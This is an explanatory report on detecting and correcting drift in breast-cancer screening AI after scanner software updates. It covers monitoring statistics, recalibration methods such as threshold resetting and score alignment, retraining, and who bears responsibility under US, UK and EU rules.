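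n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, n is about 85 cancers. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, the programme must screen about 10,600 women to find that many. A clinic that screens 200 women a week would need about a year, plus follow-up time.

A change in the recall rate shows much sooner because the rate includes every woman screened, whether or not she has cancer. In the earlier example, where all scores rise by the same amount, the recall rate goes from 5.5% to 13.2%. Detecting that rise takes about 90 women by the same formula, fewer than the clinic screens in a week.

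The figure of 85 applies only if the programme knows the original sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate that too, it needs about 200 cancers from before the change and 200 from after. The researchers who tested Google's AI similarly estimate that comparing subgroups of women takes about 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points either way. They equate this to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at their own detection rate of eight per 1,000 it would take about 19,000 to 25,000. The same arithmetic applies to women examined on one type of machine.

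### Control charts

These calculations suit a single comparison, such as before and after a planned upgrade. For continuous monitoring, a hospital can plot its recall rate on a control chart. With a normal rate p and n women in each period, the usual limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a normal recall rate of 5.5% and 200 women a week, the limits are 0.7% and 10.3%. The upward shift to 13.2% would cross the upper limit in the first week about nine times out of ten. The downward shift to 1.9% would cross the lower limit in only about one week in ten. If staff plotted the rate every four weeks instead, the lower limit would rise to 3.1%, and the rate for the first full four weeks after the downward shift would almost certainly fall below it.

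Cancers are too rare for weekly percentages, so a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart suits them better. Here the chart adds points for each cancer, according to how much more likely the result would be if sensitivity had fallen. A missed cancer is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, and a detected cancer is slightly less likely:

missed: ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69

detected: ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.12

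Each missed cancer adds about six points to the total, and each detected cancer subtracts about one. The total never goes below zero. At 90% sensitivity, the subtractions tend to offset the additions, but at 80% the total rises.

If the chart raises an alarm at 20 points, it will detect the fall after 37 cancers on average, or about 4,600 screens. That is less than half the number needed for the single comparison, but the chart also raises more false alarms, about one for every 250 cancers. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but delay detection of the fall.

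A risk-adjusted chart accounts for differences between patients, so that a month with an unusual mix of patients is not mistaken for drift. The *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* trial used such charts to follow the scores of two chest X-ray products, and the scores stayed stable for most findings. The charts did not track the AI's errors, so they could not show whether it had become less accurate.

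### Following calibration over time

If the AI gives probabilities, a hospital can turn the comparison of expected and actual cancers into a running total:

running total = Σ (y_i − p_i)

Here y_i is 1 if woman i has cancer and 0 if she does not, and p_i is the risk the model predicts for her. The total should stay close to zero. It falls steadily if the model overstates risk and rises if the model understates it. In the example of shifted scores, the total after 1,500 women would be about −16 with the upward shift and +7 with the downward one. The clinic would screen that many women in less than eight weeks, but it would have to wait for follow-up to count the cancers properly.

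The running total misses errors that cancel out. To detect these, staff can redraw the calibration curve every month from the most recent cases and track its intercept and slope. They can also give older cases less weight, so that the curve responds sooner to a change. But the curve requires about 200 cancers, and finding that many would take 25,000 screens, or well over two years at this clinic. By then the scanner may have had more than one software update, and the curve would average over cases from several software versions.

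Redrawing the curve is therefore more practical for common diseases, or for groups of hospitals that pool their outcomes by scanner model and software version. In December 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration hired ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical devices, to build a public monitoring tool from 12 months of data on AI devices in American hospitals. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. The tool will reveal more about scanner changes if the hospitals record the scanner's software version with each result.

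## How can a model be corrected after the scanner changes?

After a scanner change, a hospital can adjust the model's threshold, transform its scores or ask the developer to retrain it. *Learning from drops*, a review of AI for cancer tests on blood and other fluids, recommends matching the size of the correction to the fault, from adjusting the predicted risks to rebuilding the model.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it needs from the new scanner |
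|---|---|---|
| Threshold resetting | Recall rate and operating point | Recent scores |
| Prevalence correction | Risks, if only the frequency of disease has changed | The new prevalence |
| Score alignment | Shifted or stretched scores | A few hundred examinations, without diagnoses |
| Logistic recalibration | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Diagnosed cases |
| Isotonic regression | Risks with an irregular pattern of error | Many diagnosed cases |
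| Retraining | Lost ranking | Usually many images with diagnoses |

### Moving the threshold

In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer and the model recalls everyone who scores at least 1.645. New processing software raises every score by 0.5, which increases the recall rate from 5.5% to 13.2%. The programme can restore the original rate without waiting for diagnoses by raising the threshold to 2.145, the value that 5.5% of recent scores from the new software reach.

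| | Before the update | After, old threshold | After, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.645 | 1.645 | 2.145 |
| Recall rate | 5.5% | 13.2% | 5.5% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 80% | 64% |
| Stated risk at the threshold | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| True risk at the threshold | 2.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Cancers expected from stated risks | 80 | 184 | 184 |

With the new threshold, the same women are recalled as before the update, but every stated risk is still too high. This does no harm if the software only shows a flag. But if doctors see the risk and use it to decide how soon to examine a woman, they will overestimate the urgency.

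A threshold set from a small sample is imprecise. With 500 examinations, only about 27 scores lie above the threshold, and the true recall rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 7.5%. Google's researchers reset their thresholds in London after two weeks. Besides a target recall rate, they wanted to keep the predicted number of arbitration cases below 2.5 times the number without AI, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

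The sample must also resemble the women the programme screens. Schurz and colleagues set thresholds for three AI systems on Swedish mammograms. Leaving women with extremely dense breasts out of the sample barely affected the AUC but raised false positives among all women by 27% to 35%. Using only invasive cancers to set the threshold raised false positives by 38% to 42%.

### Recalibrating the stated risks

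Logistic recalibration changes the risks themselves. It works on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The intercept a moves all the risks up or down, and the slope b changes their spread. A statistician estimates both from patients with known diagnoses. In the example, the update multiplied all the odds by e, so the right values are a = −1 and b = 1. A stated risk of 7.4% then becomes 2.8%. In the earlier case, where each score's distance from the threshold grew by half, a is −1.18 and b is 0.67, and a stated risk of 28% becomes 14%.

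Platt scaling applies the same idea to a raw score s that is not a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

A calibration model converts each score into a probability. Scores from Google's mammography model were not well calibrated as probabilities of cancer, and Google's researchers suggest exploring whether a calibration model could make it easier to choose thresholds at different sites.

Estimating the intercept takes fewer diagnoses than estimating the slope. When risks are low, the intercept's standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of cancers. With 25 cancers that is 0.2, so the corrected odds could plausibly be about 1.5 times too high or too low. This is precise enough to detect a 2.7-fold error, but a clinic that screens 200 women a week would need about four months to find 25 cancers, plus time for follow-up.

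Temperature scaling has only one setting. A network produces a number z for each possible answer, and the method divides all of them by a constant T before converting them to probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ e^(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. With two possible answers, temperature scaling is logistic recalibration with a = 0 and b = 1/T, so a predicted risk of 50% does not change. Temperature scaling therefore cannot correct the shift in the example. A temperature of 0.69 would correct a predicted risk of 10% to 3.9%, but it would leave 50% unchanged when the true risk is 27%, and raise 80% to 88% when the true risk is 60%.

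Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose four equally large groups of patients, from lowest to highest score, have disease rates of 1%, 3%, 2% and 10%. The second and third rates are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and assigns risks of 1%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 10%. Because it assumes so little, the method can easily fit random variation when there are few cancers. The averaging also gives some patients with different scores the same risk, which can slightly change the AUC.

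All of these methods need data from the new scanner. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) tested temperature scaling without such data. They trained five kinds of network on digitised American film mammograms, chose temperatures of 1.38 to 2.11 on the same collection, and applied both the networks and the temperatures to Chinese, Indian and British mammograms. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.01 to 0.05, and the ECE remained at 0.30 or higher in the worst cases. The AUC had also fallen by 0.165 to 0.320, which temperature scaling cannot repair.

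The collections in that study differed in more than equipment. About 40% of the American images showed cancer, compared with 16% to 70% in the other collections, and the women and the method of diagnosis also differed.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

The arithmetic correction for a pure prevalence shift, with π for prevalence, is:

corrected odds = stated odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

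Suppose the screening clinic also starts examining women with symptoms, and 10% of its patients now have cancer. The odds of cancer before the mammogram rise by a factor of 13.8, from 1/124 to 1/9. For a woman who scores 2.0, the average for cancers, the corrected risk is 45%, compared with 5.6% under the old prevalence.

The calculation needs an estimate of the new prevalence but no diagnosed images. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested such corrections on 30 medical imaging tasks and found that temperature scaling alone was not enough when prevalence changed.

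### Replacing each score with its equivalent on the old scanner

In 2023, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues proposed unsupervised prediction alignment in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. "Unsupervised" means that the method needs no diagnoses. It has three steps:

1. Collect the model's scores for the reference set and for recent examinations from the new scanner.
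2. Find the percentile of each new score among the scores from the new scanner.
3. Replace it with the reference score at the same percentile, drawing straight lines between the known points.

In symbols, where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s:

aligned score = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

In the example, 5.5% of women score at least 2.145 after the update. Before the update, 5.5% scored at least 1.645, so a woman who now scores 2.145 gets an aligned score of 1.645. The same procedure lowers every other score by 0.5. The old threshold then works again, and the stated risks are correct. Resetting the threshold to restore the recall rate matches the new scores to the old ones at only one point on the scale.

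Alignment also keeps a score's meaning the same across scanners, so radiologists would not have to learn a different scale for each device, as in St Gallen. It also avoids separate thresholds, which Blum and colleagues say could be harder to run, although they did not test alignment.

The underlying technique, histogram matching, was already a standard way to make image brightness comparable. In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer thought applying it to scores was so straightforward that they would have been surprised if AI companies were not already doing it.

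### Results on three manufacturers' mammograms

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a standard network to detect breast cancer. They used 3,221 examinations from Hologic machines to set its threshold at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity, then ran it on images from three other manufacturers. For each manufacturer, they used 1,000 examinations to fit the alignment and 2,500 others to test it, and repeated this 500 times. The table gives sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

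| Manufacturer | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment made a large difference on Giotto images. On Siemens and GE images, it hardly changed the sum of sensitivity and specificity, but it restored the balance between them. The sum is a poor measure of whether a programme has returned to its intended operating point. For example, a sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 70% gives the same sum as 80% for both, but causes many more false alarms.

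Alignment reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on the new scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 measured on the reference set. Calibration was poor even on the reference set, perhaps because 23% of the images used to train the network showed cancer, compared with about 2% in screening. A hospital that wants accurate risk estimates still has to recalibrate them using diagnoses.

As few as 250 examinations from the new scanner were enough to restore the balance, and 500 gave close to the best results. But this threshold flagged nearly a fifth of the images. A programme that recalls 5.5% of women should collect more examinations, because only about 14 in a sample of 250 would be above its threshold.

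Roschewitz and colleagues simulated a software update that sharpened images, and refitted the alignment each week to the previous two weeks of examinations. The model soon returned to its intended balance. This design makes a delay unavoidable, because the alignment relies entirely on old images in the first week after an update and on an equal mix of old and new images in the second. It fits the new software only from the third week.

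Real updates can change much more than sharpness, as the one in Aberdeen may have. Several members of the team worked for Kheiron, the company that developed Mia, and Kheiron had a commercial interest in a simple fix for threshold problems. But the team published its code and the model's outputs, so others can check the calculations.

### How alignment can hide cancers

Alignment makes the new scores match the old distribution, whatever caused the difference. If cancer has become more common, high scores should also become more common, but alignment will wrongly lower them.

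Suppose again that 10% of the clinic's patients now have cancer, and that the scanner has not changed. The table shows the results for 10,000 women.

| | Original scores | Aligned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| Cancers found, out of 1,000 | 639 | 421 |
| Healthy women recalled, out of 9,000 | 450 | 126 |

Alignment brings the recall rate back to normal but misses 218 more cancers, because it lowers a typical cancer score from 2.0 to 1.51, which is below the threshold. A woman whose original score is 2.0 has a true risk of 45%, but alignment would lower the software's stated risk from 5.6% to 2.2%. Resetting the threshold to restore the old recall rate would miss the same cancers.

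Alignment is much less risky in ordinary screening. If cancer prevalence only doubled, from 0.8% to 1.6%, alignment would lower sensitivity from 64% to about 62%. The risk is greater in hospitals where the mix of patients can change quickly, for example when a scanner moves from a screening unit to a cancer clinic.

Another reviewer asked how an automatic system would avoid applying the correction to the wrong kind of shift. The authors replied that hospitals should also monitor patients' characteristics, and could wait a few days after detecting a shift before correcting it so that staff can look for other causes. If staff know the new prevalence, they can first resample the reference set to match it. The authors also added an experiment on tissue slides in which they changed only the prevalence. Alignment moved the scores further when the change was larger, which supports using the size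 of that movement as an alarm. They did not report how many diagnoses became wrong.

If a hospital reconstructs the same scans both the old and new way, staff can compare each person's two scores and fit a conversion between them. They do not need to assume that prevalence has stayed the same.

### Why alignment cannot restore lost ranking

Alignment never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot improve the AUC. In the earlier example of random error, alignment would restore the normal recall rate, but sensitivity would be only 42%, the same as with a higher threshold. The stated risks would add up to 80 cancers, the right number, because the scores would have the same distribution as before. But individual risks would still be wrong. For example, a woman with a stated risk of 31% would have a true risk of about 15%.

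The same reviewer argued that this makes alignment useful in very few situations, because a model trained on one manufacturer's images may rank patients less accurately on another's. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that their model had an AUC of about 0.89 on all four manufacturers' images, and that networks often keep their ability to separate diseased from healthy cases when the images change.

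Evidence supports both arguments. The AUC also stayed high when Google's mammography AI flagged too many women in London. But if Hickman and colleagues had aligned their Hologic network's scores on GE images, the recall rate would have been normal while the women recalled were chosen almost at random. Before aligning scores, a hospital therefore needs evidence that the model still ranks patients well, and scores without diagnoses cannot provide it.

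The reviewer also noted that British and Hungarian women might differ, and all the Giotto images came from Hungary. The authors conceded this but thought it mattered more that alignment had restored the balance regardless. The Giotto result is good evidence that alignment worked on that collection, but not that the scanner alone caused the problem.

### Making calibration more robust in advance

Developers can also try to make a model's probabilities more reliable on future scanners without knowing which scanners those will be. In July 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues published a comparison of ways to do this, using 420 models and eight image classification tasks. Four tasks involved medical images, covering breast density, chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease and cancer in tissue slides. The others used images such as animal photographs and drawings. The breast density classifiers were trained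 on images from one machine model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and tested on images from five others.

For single models, the most effective step was to add unrelated images when fitting the calibration. The researchers used photographs of textures, about 10% as many as the ordinary calibration images, and labeled every answer as equally likely for them. This probably helps because it makes the model less confident, and models are often overconfident on unfamiliar images. Simple temperature scaling with these photographs did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data.

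On several tasks, including chest X-rays, eye disease and tissue slides, methods that improved calibration on shifted images made it worse on familiar ones. A hospital that rarely changes its equipment might therefore be better off with ordinary calibration.

Two training techniques also helped. Label smoothing trains the network on labels that are slightly less than certain, and entropy regularisation penalises overconfident predictions. Used together, they gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) under shift on seven of the eight tasks when the model wasn't calibrated after training, but they brought no consistent benefit when it was.

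Models built on foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Averaging the probabilities of three models also helped. Calibrating each model before averaging worked better on shifted images, while calibrating the average worked better on familiar ones. The texture photographs often made combined models worse, so using every technique at once is not always best.

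Foundation models are not always well calibrated. In the study by Gabbualoy and colleagues, one trained on mammograms and their reports had an ECE of 0.40 on Chinese images. None of the medical tasks in the 2025 comparison involved detecting cancer on screening mammograms. The comparison also calculated ECE from each model's most probable answer. In cancer screening that answer is almost always "no cancer", so a model could have a good ECE and still be poorly calibrated for the few women near the threshold.

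### When to retrain

Retraining is the remedy when the model no longer ranks patients well enough. Google's researchers expect, but did not test, that moving the threshold can compensate for moderate drift and that substantial changes in how images are made may require retraining.

Developers usually fine-tune the existing model, which means they continue training it on new images. *ReclAIm* (2025), a system for monitoring and correcting imaging AI, offers several types of fine-tuning. Training only the final layer suits small amounts of data and minor changes. Training every layer lets the model adapt the most, but may make it less accurate on images from older scanners.

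*Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) reports an extreme example of forgetting. Training every layer on a new type of image gave 94% accuracy on that type, but accuracy fell from 99% to 27% on kidney CT and from 91% to 33% on brain MRI. Freezing the original network and adding small trainable parts left the old results unchanged, but accuracy on the new images was about four percentage points lower. A new scanner of the same type is a much smaller change and will probably cause less forgetting, but a hospital with several scanners should still test a retrained model on all of them.

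A different type of model may also work better after the change. After an update to ultrasound software that measures the stiffness of breast lumps, some models worked well with the new version while others generalised poorly, according to *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*.

A developer also needs a rule for deciding whether the retrained model is better. *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), a system that adapts models for outlining organs, replaces the old model only if the new one improves by a set margin on separate selection cases. In one CT experiment, overlap with the correct outline rose by 0.028, which was below the margin, so the system kept the old model even though the new one was substantially better on the test cases. A strict rule prevents harmful updates but will reject some useful ones, especially when there are few selection cases.

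Like any new version, the retrained model needs its own threshold and a complete test. A hospital generally can't retrain a commercial product itself, and even a simpler correction may need the supplier's agreement and regulatory permission.

### Choosing, checking and reversing a correction

The first task is to identify the kind of shift, for example with the four-step procedure that Roschewitz and colleagues developed. The choice then depends on what the evidence shows:

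- If only the prevalence has changed, correct the risks for prevalence and do not align the scores.
- If the images have changed but the ranking is intact, and staff see only flags, reset the threshold for the affected scanner.
- If staff also see scores, align them so that they keep their old meaning, and recalibrate with diagnoses if the software states risks.
- If the ranking has worsened, stop using the AI on that scanner until the developer has retrained it and the hospital has tested it again.
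- If nobody knows whether the ranking is intact, let radiologists read the images without relying on the AI while staff collect evidence.

The quickest check is the recall rate on examinations that staff did not use to fit the correction. If a programme sets its threshold on 500 examinations to recall 5.5%, the rate in the next 500 could easily fall between 2.7% and 8.3% by chance. A rate outside that range suggests the correction is wrong or something else has changed. Checking sensitivity and calibration requires diagnosed cases, so the hospital should continue to check both as diagnoses arrive.

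A correction can also help patients whom the model has already scored. If an update had lowered every score by 0.5, the programme could correct the stored scores of the 10,000 women and find 354 who should have been recalled, including 16 with cancer.

The hospital should keep the original score, the corrected score and the version of the correction for every examination, so it can undo the correction or recalculate the results. It should also link each correction to the scanner's software version. If the manufacturer withdrew the update that raised the scores and the clinic went back to the old software, leaving the threshold at 2.145 would reduce the recall rate to 1.9% and sensitivity to 44%. Staff would have to restore the old threshold on the same day.

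## Who is responsible for detecting and correcting drift?

Suppose a scanner maker updates the software on a clinic's mammography machines and every AI score rises by 0.5, as in the earlier example. The AI now flags 13.2% of women instead of 5.5%. The scanner maker knows what it changed in the images, the clinic knows the date of the update, and the AI maker controls the model. The regulator will probably hear of the problem only if one of these three reports it.

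As of December 2026, the law in the United States, Britain and the European Union places most duties for an AI product on its maker. Hospitals have a few legal duties and a great deal of professional guidance, which they don't have to follow. Scanner makers are responsible for their own machines, but their responsibility for the effect on another company's AI is unclear.

### Change control plans in the United States

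An American device maker generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a product's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the FDA has also had the legal power to authorise future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. The maker can then make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

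Unlike the statute, the FDA's advice on writing a plan is not binding. The agency first finalised that advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the August 2025 edition is now current. The 2024 text divides a plan into three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed beforehand, and release the update. The third weighs the benefits and risks.

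A maker that departs from its plan will probably need a new submission. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but needs a new submission because it has to check the software against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. If a maker sells a product in breach of its plan, the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

The table applies this advice to the mammography example. The answers about thresholds and automatic adjustment are inferences, because none of the FDA's six worked examples involves either one after a scanner change.

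| Response to the scanner update | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| The AI maker shows that the unchanged model works with the new scanner software | Yes |
| The AI maker retrains the model on images from the new software | Yes, if the plan includes retraining |
| The AI maker sets a different threshold for the affected machines | Probably |
| The product adjusts its own scores automatically | Possibly |
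| The AI maker adds detection of another disease | No |

The FDA lists new makes, models and versions of an imaging system among the changes that may be suitable for a predetermined change control plan. In one of its hypothetical examples, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Under the plan, the manufacturer can extend the software to more X-ray machines without a new submission after showing that it performs equally well on them. Adding the ability to detect collapsed lungs would require a new submission, however accurate the new function was.

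Local thresholds fit the advice fairly well. An AI maker's plan can include changes that differ between sites if the maker explains which local conditions justify them. The maker could name the scanner's software version as one such condition, then specify how many examinations it will collect and how it will calculate the new threshold.

Automatic recalibration is harder to justify. The FDA will consider plans in which software makes the changes itself, and suggests that makers limit how far those changes can go. The score alignment described earlier would need a strict limit, because it can hide cancers. The maker would also have to show that the adjusted product still finds cancers, which takes more diagnosed cases than one clinic can usually supply.

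A plan also allows the AI maker to make the planned changes, but the FDA does not count it as a breach if the maker never makes them. A maker could therefore have a plan that covers new scanner software and still leave the clinic's threshold wrong, perhaps because nobody told it about the update.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI products throughout their life cycle is still a draft from January 2025. Finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October (Taylor, 2026).

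### Professional guidance for American hospitals

The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine have a joint practice parameter that describes what a hospital should do. The college approved this educational document in May 2026 and warns against using it in court as a legal standard of care. Courts may still take it into account. The document cites a concurring opinion from a 2003 Arizona case, which found the published standards of medical organisations useful in deciding what care a patient was owed.

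The college advises each practice to set up a governance group that includes at least one imaging physician. The AI maker should not take part in decisions about its own product. The group oversees acceptance testing before the AI is used and keeps an inventory of each product's version, test results, drift checks and rules for selecting its images. The inventory should also identify any FDA change control plan, so staff can see which changes the maker may introduce without a new review.

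After deployment, the practice should continuously monitor accuracy, calibration, drift and whether the right images reach the AI. The college does not list scanner software versions among the key inventory entries, but it expects medical physicists to assess how changes in protocols or hardware affect the AI. In the mammography example, the physicist is therefore the person most likely to connect the extra flags with the update.

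Practices should also decide who has the authority to take an AI product offline. The college suggests specific stop rules only for children. Its criteria are a significant loss of accuracy, repeated routing errors, or radiologists overriding the AI unusually often over a long period. It gives no numerical limits and no rule for a scanner change, so a clinic would have to write its own. For example, a clinic that screens 200 women a week could suspend the AI if the weekly flag rate went above 10.3%, the upper control limit calculated earlier for a clinic of that size.

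The college holds that practices and their physicians are ultimately responsible and liable for care that involves AI. They therefore bear the legal risk of an update, even though the two manufacturers know far more about what it did.

Nobody currently has to inspect these arrangements. The college's ARCH-AI programme is voluntary. AHRA, an association of imaging managers, says it recognises organisations that attest to having governance, testing and monitoring in place. Formal accreditation may follow. AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report on a talk by radiologist Tessa Cook, cites a 2025 paper that expected the college's council to approve accreditation in spring 2027.

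### United Kingdom

British law requires AI makers to run a surveillance system throughout a product's life, in proportion to the product's risk. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to ask for the maker's surveillance plan or a summary of it. DCB0160, a clinical safety standard, also requires NHS hospitals to satisfy themselves that such a system exists.

The 2024 radiation regulations require a hospital to keep an inventory of software. For each product, the hospital must record the company, the brand name, the current version, the year it first installed the product and the year it installed the current version. The college suggests adding AI for other kinds of imaging, such as MRI, to the inventory.

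This inventory would not help much in the mammography example. The AI's version has not changed, so its entry stays the same, and the scanner's software is not on the list. Even after an AI update, the inventory only has to show the year, which is too imprecise to link the update to a jump in the flag rate. A hospital could solve both problems by adding the exact dates of AI and scanner updates to the inventory.

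Under the college's March 2026 guidance, which goes further than the law, each department should name one person responsible for monitoring and watch especially closely after a change to scanners or image processing. If the AI's performance changes, staff should contact the supplier, which may need to recalibrate or retrain the model. The hospital should set its own thresholds for running extra checks or temporarily suspending the AI.

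Staff should also report adverse incidents directly to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), whether or not the supplier does. These include events that affected someone's diagnosis or treatment, so a series of needless recalls could qualify. Missed cancers could qualify too, but staff cannot report a downward shift in scores unless they notice it.

The college uses the Aberdeen upgrade as a case study, but wrongly attributes the recall rate of nearly 50% to the upgrade instead of to the preset threshold. It also leaves out that the AI maker, not the hospital, calculated the new thresholds.

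An expert group hosted by the MHRA has considered when drift counts as a significant change in a product. This is difficult to decide because device rules usually apply to changes the maker introduces. After a scanner update, the AI product behaves differently from the one the regulator assessed, even though its maker has changed nothing.

The group's consensus paper, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), distinguishes covariate, target and concept drift. In standard usage, covariate drift is a change in the inputs, target drift is a change in how common the outcome is, and concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome. The mammography example is covariate drift. The group argues that the response should take into account how fast and severe the drift is, and considers change control plans as a way to manage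 it. The paper does not change the law, but it may influence future rules.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties already apply to AI, even though the main requirements for medical devices in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, have yet to take effect.

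The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed its requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 August 2028, even if the technical standards are late. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that the rules cover devices that need an independent assessment under EU device law, and that their makers have gained an extra year.

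A system already on the market by August 2028 will generally fall under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. This could discourage corrections. If retraining a model for new scanners counted as a significant change, it would bring the product under the AI Act, which the maker could avoid by leaving the model alone. A new threshold for one scanner seems less likely to count, but makers will want confirmation before relying on that.

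The AI Act and device law also overlap. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where certain AI Act requirements will be limited because device law already gives equal or better protection. The amendment removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports, but medical devices remain within it. Until the Commission decides, AI makers cannot be sure how much of their existing surveillance will satisfy both laws.

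### Do scanner makers have to warn anyone?

A scanner is also a medical device, so its maker must consider whether an update affects the scanner's safety and effectiveness. But the FDA's test concerns the device being changed. An update that gives radiologists clearer pictures could easily pass that test and still shift the scores of another company's AI.

Professional guidance has the same gap. The American College of Radiology asks AI makers to warn customers before they install a new version, but makes no similar request of scanner makers. Its practice parameter also excludes AI used for image reconstruction, even though it acknowledges that these tools can greatly affect the AI that reads the images. An AI supplier must know about an image-processing update to retest its product afterward.

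Scanner makers reasonably object to a broad duty because they cannot test every AI product on the market and they regard some of their processing methods as trade secrets. A narrower duty would avoid both problems. It could require them to give notice before an update, state which processing steps will change, and supply sample images processed with the old and new software. AI makers could then measure the shift in scores without learning how the processing works. Hospitals can already ask for this in their purchase contracts, although a large hospital group has far more bargaining power than a single clinic.

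### Who pays for local testing?

Neither the Royal College of Radiologists nor the American College of Radiology says who should pay for monitoring, so the hospital pays unless someone arranges otherwise. The Royal College recognises that monitoring needs funding, expertise and suitable computer systems, and notes that some NHS trusts lack the software to analyse reports automatically. The American College accepts that suppliers or regional bodies may provide some of the necessary staff.

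The cost recurs with every update. A service with five mammography machines upgraded on different dates, as in Aberdeen, would need five checks, and more if it used several AI products. The scanner maker pays nothing for the disruption, so it has little financial reason to release fewer updates or make them easier to test. Shared testing would cost less, because one set of images processed with both software versions could serve every hospital with that scanner. Each hospital would then need only a short check that its own machines behave the same way.

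### Who may change a threshold?

Hospitals can stop using an AI product, but they may not be free to adjust it. A change control plan authorises the maker, not its customers, to change the product. Staff can presumably adjust a threshold within a range stated in the product's instructions. Outside that range, the hospital would be using the product in a way the regulator has not assessed, and would take on more of the legal risk.

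One argument for central control is that correcting drift requires diagnosed cases, and an AI maker can combine them from many customers. Another is that if 100 hospitals set their own thresholds, the product would have 100 operating points, and a regulator could hardly tell whether a failure came from the model or from a local adjustment.

The FDA has so far kept central control over product changes. In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked it to exempt certain radiology AI from review before sale. The agency refused and pointed makers to change control plans, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. One of its reasons was that clearance for a device does not prove that a company is good at developing such devices. Since the agency does not assume that makers with cleared devices are competent, it is unlikely to let hospitals recalibrate products without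 any review.

Supporters of local control stress that central testing cannot predict how an AI product will work everywhere. In Fornell's *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, the radiologist Christoph Wald says that AI does not necessarily perform in a practice as it did in testing before sale. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the American College of Radiology argued that accreditation of practices could add safeguards beyond the oversight of manufacturers. The Aberdeen results support this view, since Mia's recall rate still varied between five machines of the same model after the AI maker had set a threshold for each software version.

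Local control also allows drift to be corrected faster. In a clinic that screens 200 women a week, the upward shift causes about 15 extra flags weekly. If the AI maker took two months to supply a new threshold, more than 120 women could be flagged unnecessarily. The clinic could suspend the AI in the meantime, but only if it had enough radiologists to read the mammograms without it.

The evidence favours dividing the work between hospitals and the AI maker. Hospitals are best placed to detect a change and should be able to stop the AI at once. The AI maker should calculate the correction from the hospital's images, using a method the regulator has already reviewed, and check it against cancers from many sites. When a correction is urgent, the product's instructions could let hospitals adjust the threshold themselves within a limited range. That range would need a firm upper limit, because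 a clinic short of appointments has a reason to set the threshold too high, which would cause it to miss more cancers.
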